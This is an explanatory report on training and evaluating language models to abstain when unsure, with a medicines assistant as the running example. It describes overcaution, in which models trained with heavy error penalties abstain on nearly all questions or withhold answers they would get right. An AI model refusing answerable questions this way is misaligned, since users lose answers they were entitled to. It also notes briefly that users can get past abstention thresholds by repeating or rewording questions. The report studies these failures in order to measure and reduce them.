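Before this training, raising the penalty stated in the prompt from 1 to 5 had changed the abstention rate only from 6.6% to 5.9%.

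### Collapse and lost answers

High penalties for errors can deprive a user of nearly all the right answers. At a penalty of 5, the small medical model gave about six right answers per hundred questions, compared with 50 when there was no penalty. At a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6% of the questions. That was reasonable for this model, because even the answers it gave at a penalty of 5 were not accurate enough for a 91% threshold. A more accurate model or better documents might help here, but better rewards wouldn't.

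Other models learn to abstain even when they would do better by answering. One cause is that training on hard questions also affects how a model handles easy ones. *UCPO* (2026) explains that when a model is mostly wrong, abstentions score above average, and right answers are too rare to offset the push toward abstaining. Abstaining then spreads, and a fixed reward for it does nothing to prevent this. *UCPO* instead uses a reward that adjusts during training. When Zhang and colleagues tested this method on PopQA, which has many obscure facts, the models answered too often. Two Qwen models answered about 40% of the questions and got 61% and 72% of those answers wrong.

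*Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyses training that starts with a negative average score. With a penalty of 9 for wrong answers, any model that answers everything and is less than 90% accurate starts this way. It can raise its score to zero by always abstaining, but then has trouble recovering. If only one reply in a thousand is an answer, a group of eight replies contains an answer less than 1% of the time, so there is rarely an answer to compare with the abstentions. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but its pull also fades as the model approaches total abstention.

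A collapse into abstention isn't always permanent. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10, its abstention rate on the easy ones rose to 97% about a quarter of the way through training, then fell to 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

### Abstaining on questions that look hard

A trained model may abstain from a question it could answer because the question looks difficult. On two of the logic puzzles, a model trained without a penalty was right in about 86% of its attempts, while the one trained with a penalty of 10 abstained every time. On another, the penalised model followed the same reasoning as the unpenalised one but abstained just before reaching the solution. In a sample of 44 abstentions, 59% of the explanations cited time or effort. The explanations were similar whether the abstention had avoided an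 error or withheld an answer that a less cautious model usually got right.

The style of a question can also affect how often a model abstains. Without a penalty, the small medical model was about equally accurate on short recall questions (50%) and on long case descriptions from another exam (52.5%). After training on the short questions with a penalty of 1, it answered 54% of the short ones but 76% of the long ones, and a smaller share of its answers to the long ones were right. A medicines assistant could similarly learn to abstain on rare drug names even when the leaflet is clear, and to answer familiar questions when the leaflet is wrong.

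The abstentions were still much better than random. On the maths problems where the model trained with a penalty of 1 mostly abstained, the unpenalised model was right 34% of the time, compared with 88% overall. For the model trained with a penalty of 10, the equivalent figure was 75%, so most of its abstentions on those problems withheld correct answers, as a strict threshold requires.

### Erosion by later training

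Later training can undo what a model has learned about abstaining. If developers teach a model to abstain and then reward only right answers, abstentions count as failures again. The closest evidence comes from the CRAG experiment, where rewarding only right answers cut Llama's abstention rate from an initial 7.7% to almost zero. Reasoning training may also have reduced abstention in released models.

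Training can also make a cut-off applied outside the model less reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy training often made a model's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially for Llama. A probe on the model's activations held up better, but they had to refit it after the training. The operator should therefore repeat the tests after any update to the model.

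### Stopping in mid-reasoning

When a model reasons at length, signs that its answer will be wrong may appear well before it finishes. Davidov and colleagues (April 2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value in between for abstaining. After every token, a small probe estimated the chance that the final answer would be right, and the system stopped and abstained when the estimate fell below the abstention reward. They trained the probe on finished solutions, labelling every point in a solution by whether that solution's final answer was right.

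Phi-3, a small model, answered 16% of olympiad problems correctly. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best method that decided whether to abstain before the model began answering or at a fixed point. The system saved nearly as much computing as deciding before the model began. Fine-tuning the model itself to signal when to abstain worked poorly and was often no better than never abstaining.

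The stopping rule can make a model abstain too early. Suppose abstaining earns 0.5 and the chance of success is 40%, but the next step will show whether it is really 80% or 0%, with equal odds. Waiting, then abstaining only in the bad case, is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, but the rule makes the model abstain immediately, for 0.5. The experiments covered maths and avoiding toxic text. Questions about doses usually need little reasoning, so stopping early may help less with them.

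### A trained threshold or a cut-off outside the model

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of errors at equal coverage. They trained three models on three sets of factual questions, without documents, and adjusted each outside cut-off to match the trained model's coverage. The figures are the average shares of answers that were wrong:

| Method trained to abstain | Trained model | Original model, cut-off on semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, cut-off on a probe |
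|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (r = 0) | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

TruthRL beat a cut-off applied to the original model because its training had also improved the answers. It was no better at choosing when to abstain. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined, and 84.6% of those declined using semantic entropy. When Zhang and colleagues trained each model for accuracy alone and then applied a cut-off to a probe's output, the error rate was slightly lower than TruthRL's. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL did slightly better on average on the other two models.

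Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) also favour the outside cut-off. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers and calibrated its scores on 500 questions. Coverage on TriviaQA was 30.9% with this selector and 20.2% with a calibrated P(True), and the share of wrong answers was 14.5% rather than 23.0%. Training the answering model itself with reinforcement learning gave inconclusive results across three runs.

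The selector failed on a second set of questions, NQ-Open, where it scored below a system that never answers. At a threshold of 0.85, at most 15% of its answers should have been wrong, but 34% were. Terven and colleagues checked some answers by hand and found that the automatic grader had rejected valid ones, but correcting those grades did not bring the score above zero.

These results don't show whether a model trained with a heavy penalty for wrong answers would do better than a good probe on high-stakes questions, such as those about doses. TruthRL's rewards corresponded to thresholds of at most 75%. Mohamadi and colleagues tested a 91% threshold, but only on maths and only against stated confidence. The two approaches can also be combined. For Qwen3-8B, TruthRL with a probe sometimes made fewer errors at low coverage than the accuracy-trained model with a probe, though the probe could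 not restore answers that TruthRL had already declined to give.

An outside cut-off is clearly more flexible than a trained threshold. An operator can change it in a moment, or set different cut-offs for doses and side effects, whereas changing a trained threshold requires another training run. Each of the small medical models took 21 to 33 hours of GPU time to train. In the study by Terven and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning run took about two hours and a selector run about 40 minutes, though the two used different amounts of data. In use, a trained threshold takes less computation, because the selector has to score every answer and semantic entropy requires generating several extra answers.

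An operator can audit either a model trained to abstain or a cut-off applied outside the model by counting errors on a labelled sample. The trained model has only one abstention rule to test, so the operator doesn't need to correct for trying several cut-offs. But it leaves no answer to inspect when it abstains, so Mohamadi and colleagues had to run the unpenalised model to find out what was lost by abstaining. With an outside cut-off, the operator can log each withheld answer with its score and see how many were right.

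A model trained to abstain may decline a question on one attempt and answer it on the next, so it should also be tested on repeated questions. Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained with a penalty of 1 and gave it each logic puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. A user could get past an assistant's threshold in the same way, by asking about a dose until it answers. A cut-off applied outside the model has the same weakness if its scores vary between attempts, but the operator can fix that by storing the first decision.

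## How released models and public chatbots abstain

Customers of a commercial AI model can't see whether or how its developer trained it to abstain. They can only ask it questions and count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Several organisations now publish such counts, some for models that answer from memory and some for chatbots that search the web.

### A test of hard facts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The models get no documents or search tool. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better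 than being wrong.

A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and the average is multiplied by 100. This is Chow's rule with L = 1 and c = 0, so the threshold is 0.50. The prompt doesn't mention the scoring. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure will miss out on points, because an answer that is 60% likely to be right is worth 0.2 on average. The highest-scoring model may therefore answer questions about doses too readily.

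When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that never answered would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Despite the instruction to abstain, all but one of the models attempted at least 65% of the questions. Scores then rose quickly, with GPT-6 Astra reaching 44 on the leaderboard by mid-September 2026.

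In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected some ambiguous ones, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not comparable.

A language model grades the answers and can mark one as partially correct, such as "25" when the right figure is 24.8. Partially correct answers score 0, the same as abstentions. This is too lenient for a medicines assistant, because a user could act on an incomplete answer about a dose.

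### What the hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. The formula is

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + abstained)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it does not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, or 37% of all questions. Not counting partial answers, it answered 94% of the questions, and 39% of those answers were wrong.

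The last two columns here follow from the first two in the same way:

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the four, but its answers are the least reliable. GPT-5.5's answers are the most reliable despite its having the highest hallucination rate, because it has far more factual knowledge. Haiku still gave fewer wrong answers in total, since it answered only 38% of the questions.

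The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 in 40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its rate is now 10 in 20, or 50%, even though it makes the same number of errors.

A very low rate can mean that a model hardly ever answers. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%.

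The hallucination rate also counts toward Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a more prominent ranking that combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Kalai and colleagues had asked for this kind of change to the main tests, but the weighting doesn't correspond to any fixed threshold. The model in the example would gain 2 points on the index for its 20 new right answers and lose 1.25 points for its higher hallucination rate.

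### The newest models

At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures are enough to work out roughly how often each of the two was right and wrong, and what their answers would be worth at higher error penalties with c = 0:

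| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 58.5% | 68% |
| Wrong | 4.5% | 22% |
| Partial or abstained | 37% | 10% |
| Wrong, of answers given | 7% | 24% |
| Value per 100 questions, L = 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Value per 100 questions, L = 9 | 18 | −130 |
| Value per 100 questions, L = 19 | −27 | −350 |

Fable 5.1 answers more of the questions correctly, but Carbon is the better choice whenever the penalty for an error is more than about half the reward for a right answer. With L = 19, an operator would do better to have either model abstain on every question than to release all its answers. These questions are unusually hard, and both models would probably do much better on common ones, such as the maximum dose of paracetamol.

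Chow's limit on selective risk, 1 − t, lets an outsider rule out some thresholds. Since 24% of Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, it can't have applied a threshold above 76% to accurate probabilities. For Carbon, the highest possible threshold is 93%. As with the negative scores on SimpleQA, the counts don't show whether Fable 5.1 overestimates its chance of being right or uses a low threshold.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its overall score was at most 46, which means it answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly. It made very few errors, but users would get fewer right answers from it than from Carbon.

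Hallucination rates have not moved steadily in one direction:

| Developer | Late 2025 | April 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 81% | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 92%; GPT-6 Astra: 51% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus: 48% | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% | Claude Opus 5: 50% |

Carbon's rate comes from the new questions and the others from the old ones, so part of Google's last improvement may be due to the change of test. The figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Anthropic's rate rose again with Opus 5 because the model answers more often when unsure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. An operator who switches to a supplier's newest model could therefore get a less cautious assistant,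 even if the new model is better at nearly everything else.

Extra caution alone doesn't explain OpenAI's improvement. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra's accuracy was four points higher than its predecessor's. Astra also gave about half as many wrong answers, so it must have more knowledge, be better at abstaining only when it would be wrong, or both.

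Customers may also be buying more than one model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on AA-Omniscience, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handled 9% of the questions as a fallback. The score reflects both models, so a customer whose questions trigger the fallback more often could see different results.

### What developers report

Developers publish their own results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. They can run tests that outsiders can't, but they also choose what to publish. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes a disclaimer that the scores are the highest the model got at any effort setting (how long it reasons before it answers), according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that OpenAI doesn't always properly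 explain in Astra's system card how it ran the tests.

Reporting only the best result from several settings inflates a score for the same reason that picking the best of many cut-offs on one labelled sample does. This is a bigger problem for abstention than for accuracy, because the setting that gives the most right answers may not give the fewest wrong ones. If a developer takes each figure from a different setting, no customer can get all of those results at once.

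OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA was more useful because it reported how often each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and abstained. Those three rates are enough to calculate the value of each model's answers for any L and c.

### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model abstains only for lack of knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al.) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions, such as those with a false premise or a missing detail. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in maths and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. A carefully written instruction increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

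The likely cause is training that rewards only right answers. If the owner doesn't give the dog's weight, a model trained this way could assume a typical weight and calculate a dose.

Reasoning is compatible with abstention, though. At high effort settings, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% and Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%, both far below those of earlier models from the same companies. But a model that has learned to recognise when it doesn't know an obscure fact can still miss a flaw in the question. Gemini 3 Flash, which is newer than the models in *AbstentionBench*, still answered nearly all the unanswerable questions in *DeclineCraft* when it couldn't search.

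### Chatbots that search the web

Most people use chatbots that can search the web, and these now abstain much less often on questions about disputed news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten leading tools in August 2024 and August 2025. NewsGuard asks each tool about ten false claims, posing each as a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone who wants to spread the claim. That makes 300 responses across the ten tools.

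| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Debunked the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| False, of responses given | 26% | 35% |

The first two rows are NewsGuard's headline figures, and the others are calculated from them. The share of false responses nearly doubled, but the share of debunked claims also rose. When a chatbot did respond, the chance that its response was false rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than in the headline figure.

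Per hundred prompts, the tools gave 31 more responses in 2025, 14 more right and 17 more false. With c = 0, the extra responses are worthwhile only if L is below about 0.8. For these prompts, abstaining as the older tools did was therefore better at any substantial error penalty. But all the prompts concern false claims. On ordinary news, a tool that declined in 2024 to discuss recent events may have withheld many answers that it now gets right.

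NewsGuard blames web search, because the tools now draw on unreliable sites instead of citing the date their training ended or declining to discuss sensitive topics. This is plausible and fits the controlled experiments with misleading documents. But developers also replaced the models during the year and may have relaxed their rules on sensitive topics, and the two audits used different false claims. Isolating the effect of search would require asking the same model the same questions with search on and off. The old non-responses also weren't all abstentions in the sense used here, because a tool that declines to write propaganda is refusing to do harm, regardless of its confidence in the facts.

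NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result because it sells ratings of news sites and data on false claims, and AI companies are among its target customers. This gives it a reason to choose difficult claims and emphasise the worst figure, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

Chatbots did better in a later test. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an experiment that NPR, the American broadcaster, ran with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR judged the 180 replies against NewsGuard's fact checks. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three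 quarters of the time.

NPR's figure is higher than the 65% in NewsGuard's audit a year earlier, but that isn't enough to conclude that chatbots improved. NPR tested fewer tools, used different stories, and left out requests from people trying to spread a claim. It also used only 15 stories, so a few easy ones could noticeably raise the average.

NPR's scoring had no category for abstaining. To count as a debunk, a reply had to open with a direct and accurate answer, analyse the premise or the sources correctly, and reach the right conclusion. A chatbot that said it couldn't confirm a story either way would have failed the first and last tests, so NPR would have counted its reply as a failure. The experiment therefore can't show whether the chatbots would have done better by abstaining more.

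A reply can still mislead readers if its caveat comes late. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A scoring system that treats any expression of uncertainty as abstaining could count this reply as an abstention, even though anyone who read only the beginning would believe the story.

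### When a search engine shows no summary

NPR also tested the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. An engine that shows only links in effect abstains, because it refers the user to sources without answering. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and most of its summaries debunked the false narrative. Microsoft's Bing showed one for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries failed to debunk it.

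Bing showed summaries less often than Google, but a higher share of them contained errors. If Bing was withholding its least reliable summaries, the ones it showed should have been more accurate than its average. They could still be less accurate than Google's if Bing's system was weaker overall, and NPR could not see any summaries that Bing withheld. Bing may also decide when to show a summary for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as how often people ask a question.

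The first page of search results failed to challenge the false narratives more often than chatbots did, and the summaries failed more often still. A page of results counted as a failure if every relevant link repeated the claim. An assistant that abstains and refers the user to a web search may therefore be sending them to a worse source, which makes abstaining riskier.

After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Google said it had also updated some of its responses. These changes protect anyone who asks the same questions, but they make the questions useless for a second test, because a company can fix 30 known cases without improving its system. Google also objected that such questions are rare and do not represent normal use. The objection is fair if the results are used to estimate an overall error rate, but people who ask about a new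 false story need a reliable answer even if such questions are rare.

NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed replies than in its successful ones, which suggests that bad documents contributed to the errors. Claude may have relied on false claims in these sources, or reliable reporting on those stories may have been scarce, which would make the stories harder to get right in any case. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in his own work AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. This is a reason to test an assistant with a fixed library separately on subjects where the library has little material.

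### Legal and medical tools

Professional tools that search a curated library should have fewer problems with false documents. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested three commercial research tools on more than 200 legal questions. They counted false responses separately from incomplete ones, which included refusals and answers that cited no supporting source. The incomplete category is therefore somewhat broader than abstention.

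Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%, which leaves 18% incomplete. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but gave incomplete responses to more than 60%.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI made errors on about the same share of all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI abstained far more often. Of the complete answers, about 21% were false for Lexis+ AI and more than 40% for Ask Practical Law AI, so a lawyer who got a full answer from Ask Practical Law AI had much less reason to rely on it. The companies may have changed their products since the tests, so the figures are better evidence of how such tools can fail than of how they perform now.

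Newer tests of legal and medical work penalise false statements but often give no credit for abstaining. In the current version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, as Artificial Analysis runs it, models draft documents for 120 legal tasks, and a single material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero. A draft must also pass every criterion, so one that leaves out a required point and admits it will usually score zero too. Guessing at an uncertain point therefore scores no worse than leaving it out, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

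Artificial Analysis runs a medical test with the same drawback. It has 60 questions about long, fragmented patient records, and an answer passes if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. An answer stating that the patient's allergies couldn't be found therefore fails, just as an answer with invented allergies does. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, uses criteria written by doctors and covers when to refer someone to emergency care, so a suitable referral can earn credit. But it combines everything into one score, so a hospital using it to compare two assistants could not tell which gave more wrong doses and which more often sent people to a pharmacist.

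## How people respond when an assistant abstains

The cost of abstaining, c in the threshold formula, depends on what the user does next. Here are three invented outcomes, with L = 19:

| What the user does next | Average value to the user | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a pharmacist who is right 99% of the time, after a delay that costs 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Gives up and stays in pain, which costs 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.90 |
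| Uses a website that is right 80% of the time | −3 | 3 | 0.80 |

The worse the alternative, the more readily the assistant should answer.

### Telling people that the model has abstained

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested what to tell a person when a model defers a decision to them. The 198 participants judged whether photographs from wildlife cameras showed an animal. The model had deferred on all 80 photographs, and its prediction was correct for exactly half of them.

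Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Showing them the model's guess lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. The guess did the most harm on photographs where it was wrong. People who saw only the guess were right about these 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other messages.

The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder once they knew a photograph was difficult, but they didn't test this, and they doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other tasks. Still, the finding is a reason for a medicines assistant that abstains not to add a guess such as "but it may be 6 g".

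Knowing that a system has abstained can also lead people astray. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing failure, described in written cases. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and an AI gave each condition its own score. One group saw every score. For the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced all the wrong scores and a few right ones. These are the results for the conditions with scores marked for withholding:

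| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left untreated despite needing it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The difference between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% is statistically significant. Clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, though the two groups also differed in age and profession.

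The wildlife model withheld its whole answer, while the clinical one withheld only one part. A medicines assistant also withholds part of its answer if a user asks whether a drug is safe to take with three others and it answers for only two. The user could take silence about the third to mean that it's safe, so the assistant should say that it couldn't check the third and that taking it with the drug may be dangerous.

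### Answers that sound unsure

A hedged reply still gives an answer, but it might prompt the user to check it. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right for four of the eight questions. For two of these three groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge.

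| What participants saw | Questions they got right |
|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 63.9% |
| Half beginning with a phrase like "It's not clear, but" | 67.9% |
| Half beginning with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge offset most of the harm from plain answers, but people without the AI did at least as well. Of those without it, 92.9% searched the web themselves, compared with 19.1% of those who saw plain answers. Plain answers cut people's accuracy from 64.7% to 33.0% when the AI was wrong and raised it from 77.9% to 88.5% when the AI was right. People with a more accurate assistant could therefore have done better than those who searched on their own.

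First-person hedges also made participants less willing to use the system again, at 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for plain answers.

Other wordings have much larger effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". In the medical experiment, participants still agreed with 73.4% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Those answers then gave details and links, which may have restored people's confidence, and some participants would have reached the same conclusion on their own.

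In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied what people infer from a model's wording by showing 301 participants answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers also varied the wording to express low, medium or high certainty. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were closer to the model's actual accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

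An operator therefore can't count on users to notice which fluent answers are doubtful. Withholding an answer that falls below the threshold is safer than releasing it with a mild caveat.

### Referring questions to an expert

Suppose the assistant refers a question to an expert who is right with probability h, and the wait costs the user d. Answering is worth p − (1 − p)L, and referring is worth h − (1 − h)L − d. The assistant should therefore answer when

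p > h − d/(1 + L)

If the expert is right 85% of the time on the deferred cases and waiting carries no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is 0.85. The error penalty L doesn't affect it because a wrong answer does the same harm whoever gives it. If the expert's errors were ignored, the threshold would be 0.95 with L = 19 and c = 0, and the assistant would refer questions on which it was 90% likely to be right. On 100 such questions, the assistant would make 10 errors and the expert 15. With the expert's errors counted and L still at 19, a waiting penalty of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80.

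What matters is the expert's accuracy on the deferred cases, which are usually harder than average. Volunteers labelled ordinary wildlife photographs with about 96% accuracy, but the participants in the experiment by Bondi and colleagues managed only about 60% on the deferred ones. (They were different people, and the researchers had chosen an especially hard set, so the gap is exaggerated.)

The expert's accuracy can also vary from case to case. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, an early system for medical images that accounts for this when choosing between an existing diagnostic model and a clinician. CoDoC learns from past cases for which the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis are known. For each score, it estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right,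 smoothing the estimates because few patients have the disease. It defers to the clinician at scores where clinicians do better. The operator decides how to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

In British breast screening, two clinicians read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. Compared with that procedure, CoDoC had 25% fewer false positives, detected as many cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial models. With the other two, no rule for deferring based on the model's score could have helped significantly.

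These results are calculations on past cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. The clinicians whose opinions CoDoC used had not been told that a model had deferred to them. The study of breathing failure suggests that telling clinicians this can change their decisions, so old records may give the wrong value for h. An operator should measure h with experts who are receiving actual referrals.

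### Abstaining too often or too rarely

Two systems can be equally accurate but send very different numbers of cases to experts. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two methods for detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Both had an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), but one sent 36% of patients to experts and the other sent 69%.

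These studies measured how many cases reach the experts. They did not measure whether overloaded experts become slower and less accurate, though this is plausible. A longer queue would raise d and tired experts would lower h, and both changes lower the threshold. An assistant that sends its pharmacists more questions than they can handle should therefore answer more of them itself.

Users dislike abstentions. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people an AI's replies to 18 general questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were abstentions. Participants rated wrong answers as less accurate than right ones, yet they were more satisfied with wrong answers than with abstentions. A model trained on such ratings could learn to guess, but the experiment didn't test that.

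Trust in the system as a whole was more stable. The system's average rating was about the same whether it abstained on none, two or four questions. Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the abstaining systems lower, by 0.41 points out of five. Abstaining didn't increase trust either, because participants considered the remaining answers no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

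People who consider themselves experts may become more receptive to an AI's advice if it sometimes abstains. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people each made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the AI showed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. On the last two, self-rated experts in that group switched to the AI's recommendation 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% in the group that always got advice. Among other participants, the rate was 68.1% in the group that saw abstentions and 73.4% in the group that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

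Some of the experts' increase may come from the comparison group. In that group, the AI recommended a second good option where it would otherwise have abstained, even to people who had already chosen a good one. Confident users could have found that irritating and paid less attention to later advice.

The evidence that users rephrase their questions when an assistant abstains comes from interviews, so nobody knows how common this is. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers from World Bank reports and abstains when they don't support an answer. The researchers interviewed 20 of its more than 2,200 users. Most appreciated the honesty, and one took "I don't know" as a sign of a gap in the research. Another kept rewording questions until the assistant answered, and a third said he would turn to Google if it abstained repeatedly.

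Rewording a question can get a wrong answer past a cut-off, just as repeating it can. Suppose a wrong dose scores above the cut-off for one wording in ten. If the results for different wordings are independent, a user who tries five has a 41% chance of getting the wrong dose at least once. Storing the first decision helps only if the system can distinguish a reworded question from one that adds new information.

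If an assistant almost never abstains, however, users stop checking its answers, an effect the medical experiment measured. They also become less willing to abstain themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect in experiments where participants could decline to answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

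### What an abstention should say

If a medicine's leaflet gives no maximum dose, the assistant could reply "I don't know". It could also say: "The leaflet I found doesn't give a maximum dose. Check the packet or ask a pharmacist before taking more." The user learns from the second reply what is missing and where to look.

Giving a reason makes abstentions more acceptable if they are rare. Nahar and colleagues found that when two of the 18 replies were abstentions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four abstentions, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. But the reasons were generic, either too little relevant information or conflicting information, and the replies didn't suggest where else to look.

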